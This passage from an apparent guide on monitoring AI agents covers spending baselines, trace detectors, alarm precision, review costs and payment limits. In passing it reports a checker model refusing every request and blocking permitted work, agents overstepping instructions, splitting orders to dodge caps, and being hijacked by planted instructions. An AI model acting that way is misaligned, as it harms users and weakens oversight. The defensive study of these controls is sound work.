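Similar agents can supply a baseline when an agent has little history of its own. One option is to average the group's median and the agent's median on the log scale, giving the agent's median more weight as its record grows. Suppose other laboratories' buying agents have a median order of $40, and a new agent's first five orders have a median of $120. If the operator counts the group's history as 20 orders, the new agent's median gets a weight of 5/25, and the combined median is about $50. After 60 orders, if the agent's own median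 is still $120, its weight is 60/80 and the combined median is about $91. This only works if the agents are alike, and Naagarajan and Streif's airline and retail agents were not.

The third possible baseline, and often the best, is the amount expected for the present task. If a researcher requests one $4,000 centrifuge and the agent tries to order forty, the alarm can measure the jump as the ratio of $160,000 to $4,000. Somebody has to estimate the expected amount, though, and few users will type in a budget for every request. A model could infer it from the instruction, but it should read only what the user wrote. Otherwise, an attacker who can plant text on a supplier's page could raise the expected amount along with the order.

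A sensible baseline for measuring a jump would be the task estimate, if a trustworthy one exists. Without one, the baseline would be the agent's own record, or the record of similar agents until the agent has enough of its own.

### New agents and new tasks

AWS recommends two to four weeks of data to prevent early false alarms, which make people stop trusting the system. The history needs enough observations, and it also needs to cover enough time to include regular changes in activity. At four orders a day, the buying agent makes 112 orders in four weeks. An agent that makes hundreds of calls a minute passes that number almost at once, but an hour's record contains no weekend, and two weeks may contain no end of month. If that agent pays invoices on the last day of each month, its first payment run will look like a serious anomaly.

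Even with a hundred observations, estimates of the baseline can contain considerable error. In simulations reported in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the standard estimate of the SD from 25 small groups of measurements was too low half of the time and less than 90% of the true value one time in ten. When the estimate is too low, the limits are too narrow and false alarms are more frequent. The chapter describes a correction by Gandy and Kvaloy, who resample the baseline data many times and widen the limits until the false-alarm rate is acceptable in 90% of the resamples. In an example with 100 observations, the correction raises the EWMA multiplier L from 2.938 to 3.384 and only slightly delays the detection of real shifts. The robust score also needs wider limits for small samples. In simulations by Iglewicz and Hoaglin, keeping false flags at 5% required a cutoff of 3.60 with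 40 values and 4.19 with ten.

A new agent therefore has no reliable alarm for its first several weeks, when its operator knows least about it. Hard caps and approval rules don't need any history, so they can cover this period. The operator might require approval for every order above $100 in the first month and use the manager's answers to build the baseline.

After a change of task, an old agent has almost as little relevant history as a new one. If the laboratory moves from cell culture to electronics, last month's median order is no longer a useful guide to what is normal. Rolling updates will eventually correct the baseline, but an operator who knows the date of the change can do better by restarting the baseline then. AWS recommends correlating anomalies with deployment events, so that teams can trace a shift in behaviour to a new configuration, a new model or a change in incoming requests.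 A change of model calls for the same caution as a change of task, since the new model may split the same work into more calls.

### Detectors that read the whole trace

A size test checks one number at a time. Other detectors examine the trace, meaning the sequence of tool calls with their inputs and outputs, and can find errors in actions of ordinary size.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns normal sequences of tool calls. It needs only the logs of the gateway that the calls pass through, not the agent's prompts or reasoning. It sorts the tools into levels based on which tools follow which in normal traces, and accepts tools on the same level in any order. It then cuts each trace into short units, which a language model summarises into rules with preconditions. In a clinic, for example, a referral to orthopaedics should follow a complaint such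 as knee or arm pain. The detector checks a new trace first for an unfamiliar order of tools, then for unmet preconditions.

The researchers tested it on a simulated clinic agent and a simulated procurement agent. Its best F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of anomalies caught and have a maximum of 1, were 0.965 for the clinic and 0.936 for procurement. In a red-team exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of the 140 anomalies that testers had planted in the order of an agent's steps. In one of these anomalies, which no count or cost would have revealed, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made an agent write its report on a software vulnerability before running the verification the report was supposed to describe.

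For the buying agent, this kind of detector could catch a $40 order that skipped the check on whether the supplier is approved. It might well pass a $4,000 order whose steps came in the usual sequence, unless one of the learned rules covered the amount. It is also more vulnerable to a contaminated record. By design, each new normal trace can add permitted relations between tools but never remove one. A single hijacked run among the normal traces could therefore make its sequence permanently acceptable, whereas one stray purchase hardly changes a median.

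In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small language model to recognise mistakes. They took successful runs, inserted an error at a chosen step, and had another model continue from there. The errors included faulty reasoning, wrong tool inputs, pointless loops, and carrying on after the task was finished or had become impossible. The trained model monitors a run by checking it at fixed intervals. When it finds an anomaly, it halts the agent, identifies the faulty step, and returns the agent to the point before it.

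This approach needs no history from the agent, so it suits new agents. It could also recognise a loop from its content after a few repetitions. The agent that made 15,000 calls over a corrupted ledger entry might have stopped after a handful of retries, well before its hundredth call. However, the monitor's accuracy is moderate. It scored 81.8% on a version of F1 averaged over normal and anomalous runs, and it identified the exact faulty step in 53.8% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the same model without the special training. An agent that returns to the wrong step may repeat its error, and a rollback cannot recall a payment. Roughly half of the test runs for both detectors were anomalous, so their precision would be lower where real anomalies are rare.

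Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured which parts of a trace help detect attacks. He reports AUROC, the same scale as in Naagarajan and Streif's test of transcript length, where 0.5 is guessing. The detector scored 0.64 when it used only the name of each tool, a numerical code for its inputs and the length of the response. The best version scored 0.975 with the text of inputs and responses. The numbers he tested did not include amounts or quantities, so the results don't show that simple numerical checks on those would fail.

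Zavrak also found that the score without text rose from 0.64 to 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in both training and test data, apparently because the detector had learned which tools each task uses. An operator who tests an alarm on last month's work could similarly overestimate how well it will perform on next month's.

Zavrak's detector had most trouble with attacks that changed only the input to a tool, catching 37% of them, against 87% of attacks that altered both inputs and responses. He suggests that replacing a single value, such as a file path, changes the text too little to stand out from normal variation. Comparing numbers directly can still catch a change in size. Changing a quantity from 2 to 200 adds two characters to a tool call, but it raises the log score by 6.7 for an agent with a spread of 0.3.

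## Where should the threshold be set when most alarms are false?

Lowering an alarm's threshold catches more unwanted actions but also causes more needless pauses, and most pauses are needless when unwanted actions are rare.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and 10 of them go wrong. The alarm catches 90% of the bad sessions and goes off in 1% of the good ones. On an average day it raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve points to a real problem.

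The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate (the share of unwanted sessions that raise an alarm), and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of wanted sessions that do). When b is tiny, f has much more influence on the result than d:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
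|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 5 | 1 | 83% |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked through this problem for computer security. He imagined a small installation with 100,000 logged events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both and raised about one false alarm a day, two thirds of its alarms would be right. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be right. Axelsson expected a security officer to stop paying attention long before that. He relied on studies of industrial plant operators, because nobody had tested this in computer security.

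False alarms also add up across measures. If an agent performs 500 actions a day and a monitor checks each action on three measures, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor would raise 500 × 3 × 0.001 = 1.5 false alarms a day. A company with twenty such agents would get thirty a day. Merging simultaneous alarms into one message reduces the number somewhat, because one odd action may trip two measures.

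Raising the threshold helps more, at least for large jumps. If the logarithms of the amounts are normally distributed, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% corresponds to a score of 3.09, which is $338 for an agent with a median order of $40 and a spread of 0.3. Cutting false alarms to a tenth of that rate raises the limit only to about $520, still far below a $4,000 order. The trade-off is less favourable when spending is heavy-tailed, because large legitimate orders are more common.

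A threshold that works at one rate of activity can produce too many false alarms at another. For metrics such as tokens per session, AWS recommends a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. An operator who applied the warning threshold to each of 500 daily actions would get about eleven warnings a day per measure from ordinary variation alone.

### Why published tests look better than real use

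Most tests of agent monitors use data in which attacks are common. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, TrajAD and Zavrak's detector. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

Part of the trouble is the AUROC, the measure that Zavrak reported. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless sessions flagged at every threshold, from one that flags no sessions to one that flags them all. Each share is a percentage of its own group, so the area is the same whether attacks are half of all sessions or one in a million. The area also includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags a third of all harmless work.

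To see what a good AUROC means when attacks are rare, Abbasi and his co-authors trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent runs. In some runs, instructions planted in a tool's output hijack the agent. One detector was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of features and converts it to a probability. Its features were how often the agent called each tool and ten others, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' outputs.

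This detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With a threshold chosen to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, it caught 77% of those in the test data and flagged 19% of the harmless runs. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%.

Precision also depends on the kind of harmless work the detector monitors. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, precision was 0.117 when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 0.039 when all were hard. The detector could therefore be a third as precise in a laboratory that often places unusual but legitimate orders as in one whose orders are routine.

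New tools caused a different problem. The researchers hid the names of a growing share of tools at test time to imitate an agent given tools the detector never saw in training.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | Harmless runs flagged, all known | Harmless runs flagged, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten behavioural features only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Logistic regression with tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
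| Neural network reading the sequence of calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

The best of these three detectors became the worst, and the rankings changed order when about half of the tool calls were still to known tools. At a 2% attack rate, a detector that flags 74% of harmless runs cannot have a precision above 2.7%, barely better than picking sessions at random. Randomly hiding some tool names during training prevented much of this. The network's false-alarm rate then stayed between 5% and 7%, and its AUROC fell only to 0.794.

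The detectors trained on AgentDrift also failed to transfer to AgentDojo, a benchmark that contains recorded runs of five commercial models. Every one had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52 there. Detectors could learn to spot AgentDojo's attacks, since one that reads the full text of a run reached 0.996 after training on other AgentDojo tasks. But that detector had apparently learned how each benchmark's creators wrote their data. In AgentDrift's training runs, for example, the token "2026" occurred in 74% of benign runs and under 5% of attacked ones.

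AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that needs no training on either benchmark, did transfer. It asks a language model whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. With an open Llama model, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, but its precision at a 2% attack rate would be only 0.096. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, that precision was 0.320 on AgentDojo and 0.054 on AgentDrift.

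Abbasi and colleagues tested hijacking detectors, which scored whole sessions after they ended, and the attack rates were assumed. None of this measures the precision of a dollar threshold. The base-rate formula still applies to a size alarm, and so does the advice to check a threshold on local traffic before relying on it.

### When is a pause worth its cost?

A precision of 8% can be acceptable if pauses cause little loss and the losses they prevent are large. Let p be the chance that an action is unwanted, H the loss if it goes ahead, C the loss caused by a pause, and r the chance that the reviewer stops an unwanted action.

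If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is p × H. If it pauses, the operator pays C and still suffers the loss whenever the action is unwanted and the reviewer approves it, so the expected cost is C + p × (1 − r) × H. The pause is cheaper when

p × r × H > C.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the special case in which the person never errs: escalate when the chance of being right falls below 1 − C/H. (Left to themselves, the eight models they tested applied widely differing thresholds.)

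Both costs need an estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, multiplies the reviewers' time by their hourly rate to get the cost of review, and takes the cost of an error from the customers a business would expect to lose. For the laboratory, a manager who costs $60 an hour and spends five minutes on a pause gives C = $5. If an unwanted order wastes its whole price, a pause is worthwhile when p exceeds these values:

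| Order | Reviewer stops every bad order (r = 1) | Half of them (r = 0.5) | One in ten (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 0.125% | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| $400 | 1.25% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| $40 | 12.5% | 25% | never |

With a perfect reviewer, the $4,000 order is worth pausing for if at least one such order in 800 is unwanted, and the $40 order if at least one in eight is. A poor reviewer raises every threshold, and below a certain amount, pausing loses money even if every order is unwanted. The column for r = 0.1 is plausible because testers in an Anthropic trial caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. At that rate, the minimum order worth pausing for is about $37.

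By the same rule, the logistic regression's precision of 0.076 means the operator pays for about thirteen pauses, or $66, per true alarm. That is far less than the loss if a perfect reviewer would prevent one of $4,000. With a reviewer who stops 13.6% of bad actions, the alarm breaks even when a bad action would lose about $480.

The price of an order is only a rough guide to H. If the supplier takes back unopened gloves for a 10% fee, H for a mistaken $4,000 order is $400, and the threshold on p rises tenfold. For a deleted database, H may be far greater than any amount in the tool call.

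The baseline is useful because it changes p, the probability that an order is unwanted. If one order in 1,000 were unwanted regardless of size, then with a perfect reviewer the agent should pause only for orders above $5,000, and a fixed limit would do that without any history. But an agent that buys $4,000 antibodies every week, with perhaps one bad order in 10,000, has an expected loss of $0.40 per order and should carry on. A $4,000 order from an agent that normally spends $40 is much more likely to be a mistake.

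A pause can also do harm if the reviewer refuses an order that someone needed. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a formula for a junior agent that can hand its task to a senior who gets it right with probability q. The junior should escalate its final answer only when its own chance of being right is below q − C/H. With q = 95% and the laboratory's figures for a $4,000 order, p must exceed 5.1% to justify escalating, about forty times the threshold in the first column above. This threshold is higher because the senior redoes the whole task and can spoil an answer that was already right, causing a loss of H. A manager who wrongly refuses a centrifuge usually just delays the work and annoys the researcher, so the product rule is closer to the truth for purchases, provided that C includes some allowance for those delays.

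Operators have two reasons not to apply the rule mechanically. First, hardly anyone knows p for their own agent, because p is the alarm's precision for orders of that size, and few laboratories have enough bad orders to estimate it. Second, the rule treats r as fixed, but r probably falls as pauses become more frequent. Operators therefore have a reason to limit pauses even when each one, taken alone, appears to be worth $5.

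### Trying a threshold on old logs

An operator can estimate the number of false alarms fairly easily before the alarm goes live by replaying last month's action log and counting how many actions each candidate threshold would have paused. Nearly all of those actions were wanted, so nearly all of the pauses would have been false alarms. The replay should compare each action only with the baseline as it stood just before that action, so that the action doesn't count towards its own baseline.

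A replay reveals little about misses, because an ordinary log contains few disasters. The operator can plant some by copying real orders and multiplying the quantity by 10 or 100, or by repeating one order fifty times. This tests detection only of failures somebody thought of, but it will expose gross errors such as a window of ten orders that can never produce a score above 3.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures both missed harms and false alarms. It uses 102 tasks in which a coding agent runs a harmless-looking command that destroys a protected file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command, but the code behind the command does no damage, so any block on a twin is a false alarm. Checkers that judged the text of a command tended to block both versions of a task or neither. The paper's own system ran each command in a sandbox, judged the effects,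 and undid them if it blocked the command. It let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe twins.

The $4,000 centrifuge that a researcher requested has a twin as well: the same order, placed because the agent misread a catalogue. No threshold on size can separate the two, but more information can. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the permission checkers of three coding products on recorded actions, then repeated the test with an explicit statement of what the user had authorised:

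| Product | Misses before | Misses after | False blocks before | False blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The miss rates are based on only 24, 84 and 35 unauthorised actions, but misses and false alarms both fell for all three products, and moving a threshold can't reduce both. Using a stronger model as the checker did not help. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests at the checker's second stage. Because the product blocks an action when it receives no verdict, the number of authorised actions it wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

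### Fixing the number of alarms

Operators often find it more natural to choose a tolerable gap between false alarms than a false-alarm probability. Statisticians call the average number of observations before an alarm the average run length. For a test of single values, it is one divided by the false-alarm rate, so a rate of 0.1% gives a false alarm every 1,000 actions on average. The CUSUM described earlier, with h = 5, has an average run length of 465 when nothing is wrong. That is almost four months for an agent that places four orders a day, and less than one day for an agent that takes 500 actions a day. The busier agent can use a higher h with little added delay. By a standard approximation, raising h from 5 to 8 makes false alarms about twenty times rarer but increases the delay in catching a one-SD shift only from about 10 observations to 16.

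The reviewer's time determines the alarm budget, which is the number of pauses they can review each day. A manager who has half an hour a day and spends five minutes on each pause can handle six. If the company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, the threshold should be the score that only six actions reached on a typical past day.

Designers should use the alarm budget to set the threshold in advance, not to cap the number of alarms each day. If the software paused only the six strangest actions each day and an agent placed a hundred bad orders in one day, at least 94 would go through.

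A reviewer can also see a steady number of alarms while the detector misses most attacks. When Abbasi's team moved their detectors to a domain with new tools, they tried resetting the threshold on 200 unlabelled runs to restore the earlier alert rate. This lowered the logistic regression's average false-alarm rate to between 22% and 31%, from as much as 72% in some domains. But at a 2% attack rate, the neural network then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

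The best-known example of a small alarm budget comes from Salesforce, whose Agentforce platform lets customers build their own agents. In *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a security conference talk, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described a system that reduces 1.8 million daily prompts to fewer than 30 alerts without reading the prompts. Notes on the talk's transcript, under the same title, confirm both figures and explain the method. The system compares each session with baselines for the user, the agent and the customer organisation, using measures such as the number of database calls and the share of the data the agent reads. Simple counts worked better than an elaborate query-complexity score, which the team abandoned because it mostly reflected how customers had designed their agents.

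The ratio of 60,000 prompts to one alert is less impressive than it sounds. The number of alerts is partly a choice, since the speakers advise tuning the detection logic to the desired volume. A program that picked 30 prompts at random every day would have the same ratio. The system also scores sessions, not single prompts, and the platform has about 12,000 daily active agents, so 30 alerts a day is one for every 400 agents.

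"Actionable" here means that an alert requires investigation, whether or not it turns out to be right. The notes give no count of confirmed attacks, and the team was still scoring its past alerts, so the precision is unknown. The miss rate is also unknown, and the published figures could be the same whether five or five hundred sessions a day were malicious. The team planned to run staged attacks before letting the system shut down sessions by itself, and the results would help estimate the miss rate. For now, sessions are scored 12 to 24 hours late, so the system cannot stop the action that triggers an alert.

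Reviewers can also look for misses by checking a random sample of unflagged sessions, but this takes a lot of work when failures are rare. If they check 300 sessions and find nothing wrong, the true rate of bad sessions could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean sessions, so planted failures are usually the better test.

### Logging, asking and blocking

A single threshold forces one response to fit every degree of suspicion. With several tiers, each response can have a threshold that reflects its own cost. For the buying agent they might look like this:

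| Order | Response | Cost if the order was wanted |
|---|---|---|
| $160 to $450 | Goes ahead, and appears on a weekly list | A few seconds of reading |
| $450 to $5,000 | Waits for the manager | About $5 and a delay |
| Above $5,000 | Blocked until someone changes the limit | Possibly hours |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a tiered system of automatic checks. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once, as do edits inside the project. A fast filter checks everything else and is deliberately oversensitive, flagging 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check, in which the model reasons before answering, then reviews only the flagged actions and reduces the false alarm rate to 0.4%.

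The second check makes the system miss more real violations. Among 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. The system blocks an action only if it looks bad to both checks, so the second check can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the filter missed. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

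When the system blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. The system alerts a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry, which changes the cost rule considerably. Suppose an automatic check costs five cents and stops 80% of bad orders. For a $40 order, it pays for itself once p exceeds about 0.16%, compared with 12.5% for a manager who catches every bad order and costs $5 per review. Automatic checks can therefore be worthwhile for purchases too small to justify a person's attention.

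A delay is another possible middle tier. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. The laboratory could hold a doubtful glove order until the evening, when the manager reviews the day's orders together. Waiting until the evening would not help with an agent making 250 paid calls a minute.

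### Learning from the reviewer's answers

If the software adjusts the threshold using a few months' record of which pauses the manager approved, the alarm may gradually stop catching real trouble. Axelsson lists this among the known problems of self-learning detectors, since an attacker can train the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. A tired manager can do the same by accident. If every approval raised the limit by 10%, twenty-three careless approvals would take it from $449 to above $4,000.

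An approval is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it records what the manager clicked, not whether the laboratory needed the goods. It is more reliable to check whether anyone later returned the order or disputed the invoice. The manager judges only the orders that the alarm paused, so the weekly list of smaller orders is needed as well. A mistake on that list is evidence that the threshold is too high.

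There are usually too few alarms to justify changing the threshold quickly. After twenty false alarms in a row, the true share of paused orders that are unwanted could still be as high as 14%. Pausing $4,000 orders is worth the cost if at least 0.125% of the paused orders are unwanted. Showing that the share is lower than that would take around 2,400 consecutive false alarms, or 46 years at one a week. So for the most expensive actions, a run of false alarms is never really statistical grounds for raising the threshold, though it may be a good reason to make each pause quicker to answer.

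Narrow exceptions, such as a higher limit for antibodies from one supplier, are safer than loosening the threshold for everything. After any change, the operator should replay the planted failures and reverse the change if the alarm no longer catches them.

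## How do spending limits for agents work, and how do they fail?

Any alarm will miss some bad purchases, and a spending limit caps how much those purchases can cost. When a limit fails, the fault is usually in its counter, which may update too late, reset too early or measure something other than money.

### Four simple limits and their worst case

Suppose the laboratory replaces its $5,000 cap with four tighter limits on the buying agent: $500 per order, $2,000 per day, 20 orders per day, and a list of approved suppliers.

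| What the agent does | $500 per order | $2,000 per day | 20 orders per day | Approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places one $4,000 order for gloves | blocks | blocks | passes | passes |
| Places a hundred $40 orders in an afternoon | passes | blocks after $2,000 | blocks after $800 | passes |
| Pays $400 to a fake shop | passes | passes | passes | blocks |
| Buys $400 of the wrong reagent | passes | passes | passes | passes |
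| Places four $480 orders every day for a month | passes | passes | passes | passes |

A cap per order is the easiest limit to build because it doesn't require a record of earlier orders. But an agent can get around it even without an attacker. If the software rejects a $4,000 order, an agent trying to finish its task may split the purchase into eight orders of $500. A daily limit of $2,000 would stop this after the fourth order.

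A daily limit requires a decision about when the day starts. If the counter resets at midnight, the agent can spend $2,000 at 23:50 and another $2,000 at 00:10. Counting spending over the previous 24 hours avoids this. The daily limit would still allow $60,000 a month, so the laboratory also needs a monthly limit to stop the pattern in the last row.

The limit on the number of orders is the first to stop an agent that keeps placing cheap orders. On its own, it limits total spending only loosely, because 20 orders at the $500 cap come to $10,000.

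The supplier list is the only one of the four that checks where the money goes, so it is the main defence against theft. However, if the list includes a marketplace, the agent can pay any seller there. Lists can also weaken budgets. Dakota, whose payment software lets agents spend under rules approved in advance, gives each payee a separate budget unless the rule has an overall ceiling, so adding a supplier could raise the total the agent may spend without anyone changing an amount. To prevent this, the software accepts a new payee only if the rule also limits the total amount or the total number of payments.

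With a cap of c per payment, at most n payments a day and a daily total of D, the most that one agent can lose in a day is

min(n × c, D)

For the laboratory, this is the smaller of $10,000 and $2,000. The formula assumes that the software handles orders one at a time. If m orders can pass the check before the counter records any of them, the bound becomes

min(n × c, D) + (m − 1) × c

Say the agent has already spent $1,500, and ten copies of it each try to place a $500 order at once. Each order passes the check because $1,500 plus $500 is within the limit, so all ten go through and the day's total reaches $6,500. Some systems check only whether the total has already reached the limit, without adding the new order, so they can overshoot by up to one payment. A low cap per payment is therefore useful even with a daily limit, since it limits the damage when the running total is slow to update.

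### Signed mandates and payment sessions

If the agent's own software holds these limits, a bank cannot check what the user allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) instead puts the limits in a signed document, called a mandate, that accompanies the payment.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways of using mandates. A user who is present sees the final purchase and signs a closed mandate for exactly that seller and amount. A user who will be away signs an open mandate in advance that sets limits on what the agent can buy. The screen where the user signs it must not involve a language model. The agent later writes a closed mandate for a particular purchase, signs it with its own key and presents both mandates. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment against the limits before releasing the credential, and the merchant checks the contents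 of the order. These checks must run in deterministic code, so the agent can't change the result with persuasive text.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set, including an amount range per payment, a total budget, a frequency and maximum number of uses, a list of payees, and a range of dates. All four of the laboratory's limits would fit this scheme in some form.

A signature proves what the user allowed, but it can't record how much the agent has already spent. To enforce the budget, whoever checks a payment must add up all earlier payments under the same mandate. If two companies each check some of the payments without sharing a total, each could approve payments up to the full budget. Some implementations don't keep this total yet. Farigate, a small vendor whose software verifies agents' payments, records AP2's budget and recurrence limits as evidence but does not enforce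 them.

AP2 also tries to prevent an agent from approving several purchases with one open mandate. The agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule depends on the agent's compliance, but the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a careful verifier would keep its own record of the mandates it has seen. The specification does not cover cases where one shopping agent passes its mandate to another.

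Confusion over units can also make a spending limit 100 times too high. AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, but its example sets a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. The budget definition gives no unit, and its example is 1000.00. If one program writes a $500 budget as 50000 cents and another reads that number as dollars, the agent has a budget of $50,000.

AWS offers a simpler arrangement on AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes a session with an expiry time and an optional budget, for example one hour and $100. The platform denies further payments once the session reaches either limit. The request format in AWS's *CreatePaymentSession* has only one spending field, the session total, so a cap per payment or a list of payees would need a separate control. Each new session gets a new budget. An option in AWS's command-line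 tool creates sessions automatically with a default limit, so an operator using it should restrict how many sessions an agent can start in a day.

The payments company Stripe has the user approve each purchase instead of setting a cap. This suits an agent that buys a few expensive things. If each review took $5 of a manager's time, the laboratory would spend $20 a day supervising about $160 of routine orders.

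### Counting money before or after the agent spends it

When an agent's spending reaches a set level, the system can send someone a warning and let the agent carry on, or it can impose a hard stop and refuse the next call. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that does both, which more than 12,000 developers at PayPal use to access language models. A typical rule emails the user at 90% of an allowance, then blocks requests and sends another email at 100%.

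The gateway checks the budget before each request but records the cost only after the response finishes, so the total omits requests still in progress. This is tolerable for a developer's model budget, where one request usually costs little compared with the allowance. It would be a poor design for a purchasing agent, because a single uncounted order could exceed the whole budget.

The alternative is to reserve money before each call. The software subtracts the most the call could cost from the budget, or refuses the call if the budget can't cover it, and returns any unused money afterwards. The reservation is exact for a purchase with a fixed price, but it has to be an estimate for a call to a language model because nobody knows in advance how long the answer will be.

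*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues cases in which agents' budget accounting was missing or broken. It lists 63 confirmed overruns from 21 open-source agent projects between 2023 and 2026, each supported by a quoted GitHub report. The largest loss was about $2,150, and one Claude Code user lost $235 in four days. Another 47 entries document missing budget features without a confirmed overrun. Retry loops are the most common cause, with 27 of all 110 entries, although two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately.

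Like Cyera's collection of incidents, the catalogue does not show how common the problem is. Khan also chose projects partly because they had reported such problems, and left out closed products. To reduce this selection bias, Khan examined 20 popular projects chosen without regard to budgets and found relevant reports in 12. This suggests that the problem is widespread among projects, but it does not show how often agents fail.

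In eleven entries, an agent hands work to several sub-agents. Khan reproduced this failure with three sub-agents sharing a tiny budget. Each call cost 0.023 cents, and the versions that reserved money set aside 0.031 cents per call.

| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Budget | Sub-agents that ran | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check, make the call, then record the cost | 0.06¢ | 3 of 3 | 0.069¢ | 30 of 30 |
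| Lock the counter and reserve before the call | 0.06¢ | 1 of 3 | 0.023¢ | 0 of 30 |
| Split the budget into three separate shares | 0.06¢ | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split a larger budget into three shares | 0.10¢ | 3 of 3 | 0.069¢ | 0 of 30 |

In the first version, all three sub-agents checked the budget before any of them had recorded a cost, so each saw the full amount and went ahead. The code looks correct when read line by line. Locking the counter lets only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve money from it. Khan's settings made the model nearly deterministic, so the score of 30 out of 30 shows how the race happens but not how often it happens in real use.

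The other rows show that the protection can reduce the work done. Two calls would have fitted within 0.06 cents, but two reservations would not, so the locked version ran only one call. Splitting the small budget gave each sub-agent less than one reservation, so none of them did any work.

Khan's own software splits budgets in the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects code that copies a budget or spends it twice. This made no difference for a single agent, because a four-line Python counter using the same estimates stayed within budget just as reliably. The benefit is that if a programmer forgets the lock, the compiler reports an error before the program can overspend.

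Splitting a spending limit between agents can also fail. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a library that gives a sub-agent its own allowance and subtracts that amount from the parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $100 could hand over minus $50 and end up with $150. The next version fixed the bug, which one test with a negative number would have revealed.

Several widely used tools also failed Khan's test of a single agent in a retry loop with a two-cent budget. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents, exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Khan used their built-in limits, which count steps or turns rather than money. In a related test with a smaller budget, limits of this kind let a model that wrote long answers overshoot by up to 1,395% of the budget. Two tools that do measure money also exceeded the two-cent budget every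 time, because they updated their totals after each call and so allowed one call too many. This overshoot is minor when calls cost a fraction of a cent.

### When the cost of a call is unknown

Reserving an estimated cost for each call ties up money. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. Suppose an agent has a $10 budget, each call costs $1, and the software reserves $5 per call. After six calls, $4 remains, which is less than one reservation, so the agent stops with 40% of its budget unused. It also can't make more than two calls at once, because two reservations take up the whole $10.

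Better estimates bring reservations closer to the cost. An estimator that learns from past calls reduced the typical reservation to about 2.1 times the cost. Counting the tokens exactly reduced it to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the cost, but added about one to two seconds to every call.

Models that reason before they answer are harder to budget for. Providers bill for the reasoning tokens, which users may never see, and Khan reports that the usual limit on answer length does not cover them. The software then has no reliable maximum to reserve. Khan recommends limiting reasoning through the provider's settings and keeping the local budget as a backup. He also notes that first guesses at the right reservation have been wrong by a factor of ten. Since many of the strongest current models reason before answering, operators can expect a budget for model calls to be approximate.

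Even the recorded cost can be wrong. If someone cancels a response midway, the final message that reports its usage may never arrive, and the budget will then undercount spending. Comparing the total with the provider's bill would reveal the error, but only later.

### Spending caps from cloud providers

The ledger agent and the DN42 agent both ran up cloud bills that a cap at the provider could have limited. Until recently, the large providers mostly sent warnings. Google announced spend caps in July 2026, and AWS announced spend limits in September.

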